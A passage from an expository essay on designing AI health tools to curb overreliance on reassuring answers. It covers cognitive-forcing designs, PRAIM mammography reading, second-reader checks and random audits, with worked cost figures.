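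Limiting any advice about monitoring would also help. "Compare it with today's photograph in a month" gives an anxious person a definite time to look, whereas "keep an eye on it" could lead her to look every hour. With this approach, users wouldn't have to disclose a diagnosis, a requirement Guo and colleagues oppose on privacy grounds. But they tested only single questions, so their work provides no evidence that it would help over a longer conversation. A chatbot might also mistake a sick person's persistence for anxiety, and one that can't remember earlier conversations wouldn't detect the repetition.

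### Asking for the user's judgement first

Designers can also try to make people think before they see the AI's answer. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and two colleagues tested three "cognitive forcing" designs with 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. One made people decide before seeing the AI's advice, another made them wait for it, and a third showed it only on request. Taken together, the designs reduced how often people followed wrong advice, compared with showing the advice and an explanation straight away. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this most.

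Later designers have faced the same problem. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025), which describes a tool for spotting weak arguments online, notes that making people wait can reduce their overreliance on an AI, but that people dislike waiting. Extra time also may not improve their judgement. Students in Puppart and Aru's experiment who took longer tended to accept wrong advice less often, but also to reject correct advice more often.

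PRAIM is a more practical version of the idea because radiologists had to commit to a reading before any alert appeared. This kept the AI's marks from influencing the first reading and added no time when there was no alert.

Writing down an answer first is less promising for the woman with the mole. If she writes that it is probably harmless and the chatbot then agrees, she may just become more confident, as people did in the symptom-checker experiment. It would be better to first ask her what she would do about the mole if she had no chatbot, since she might say she would see a doctor.

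### Second checks and random audits

A system can also check its own reassuring answers before the user sees them. This has a large advantage over a warning because it doesn't rely on users to question the news they hoped for. In the screening example, the provider could send the 446 riskiest all-clears to a doctor and correct up to seven mistakes. If all seven were corrected, the provider would pay for about 64 reviews per mistake. With a warning, users would have to pay for the reviews themselves.

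The best evidence again comes from mammography. In Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023), *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading*, two radiologists read each mammogram as usual, then an AI acted as an extra reader and flagged cases for another human review. The researchers estimate that this could find 0.7 to 1.6 additional cancers per 1,000 women. It probably helped that the extra reader was a machine rather than another person. A second chatbot would be a much weaker check on the first, because chatbots often miss the same cancers.

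A second check can also go wrong without anyone noticing. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. The AI detected 25% of the cancers diagnosed between screening rounds. But when the researchers ran it on new mammograms at 12 sites, without letting it affect patients' care, the new data differed enough from the old that they had to reset the AI's threshold.

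Random audits can reveal this kind of change. They find too few misses to protect many individual users, but they can show whether the targeted check still works.

Suppose a provider gives a million all-clears with the same error rate, sends the riskiest 5% for review, and has doctors audit a random 47,500 of the rest. The doctors should find about 17 misses if the risk score works as before and about 53 if it has become no better than chance, a difference the provider would almost certainly notice. A clinic with 8,920 all-clears that audited 446 of its unflagged ones would expect to find 0.16 misses in the first case and 0.5 in the second. It would most likely find none either way, so it would need to pool its results with other clinics.
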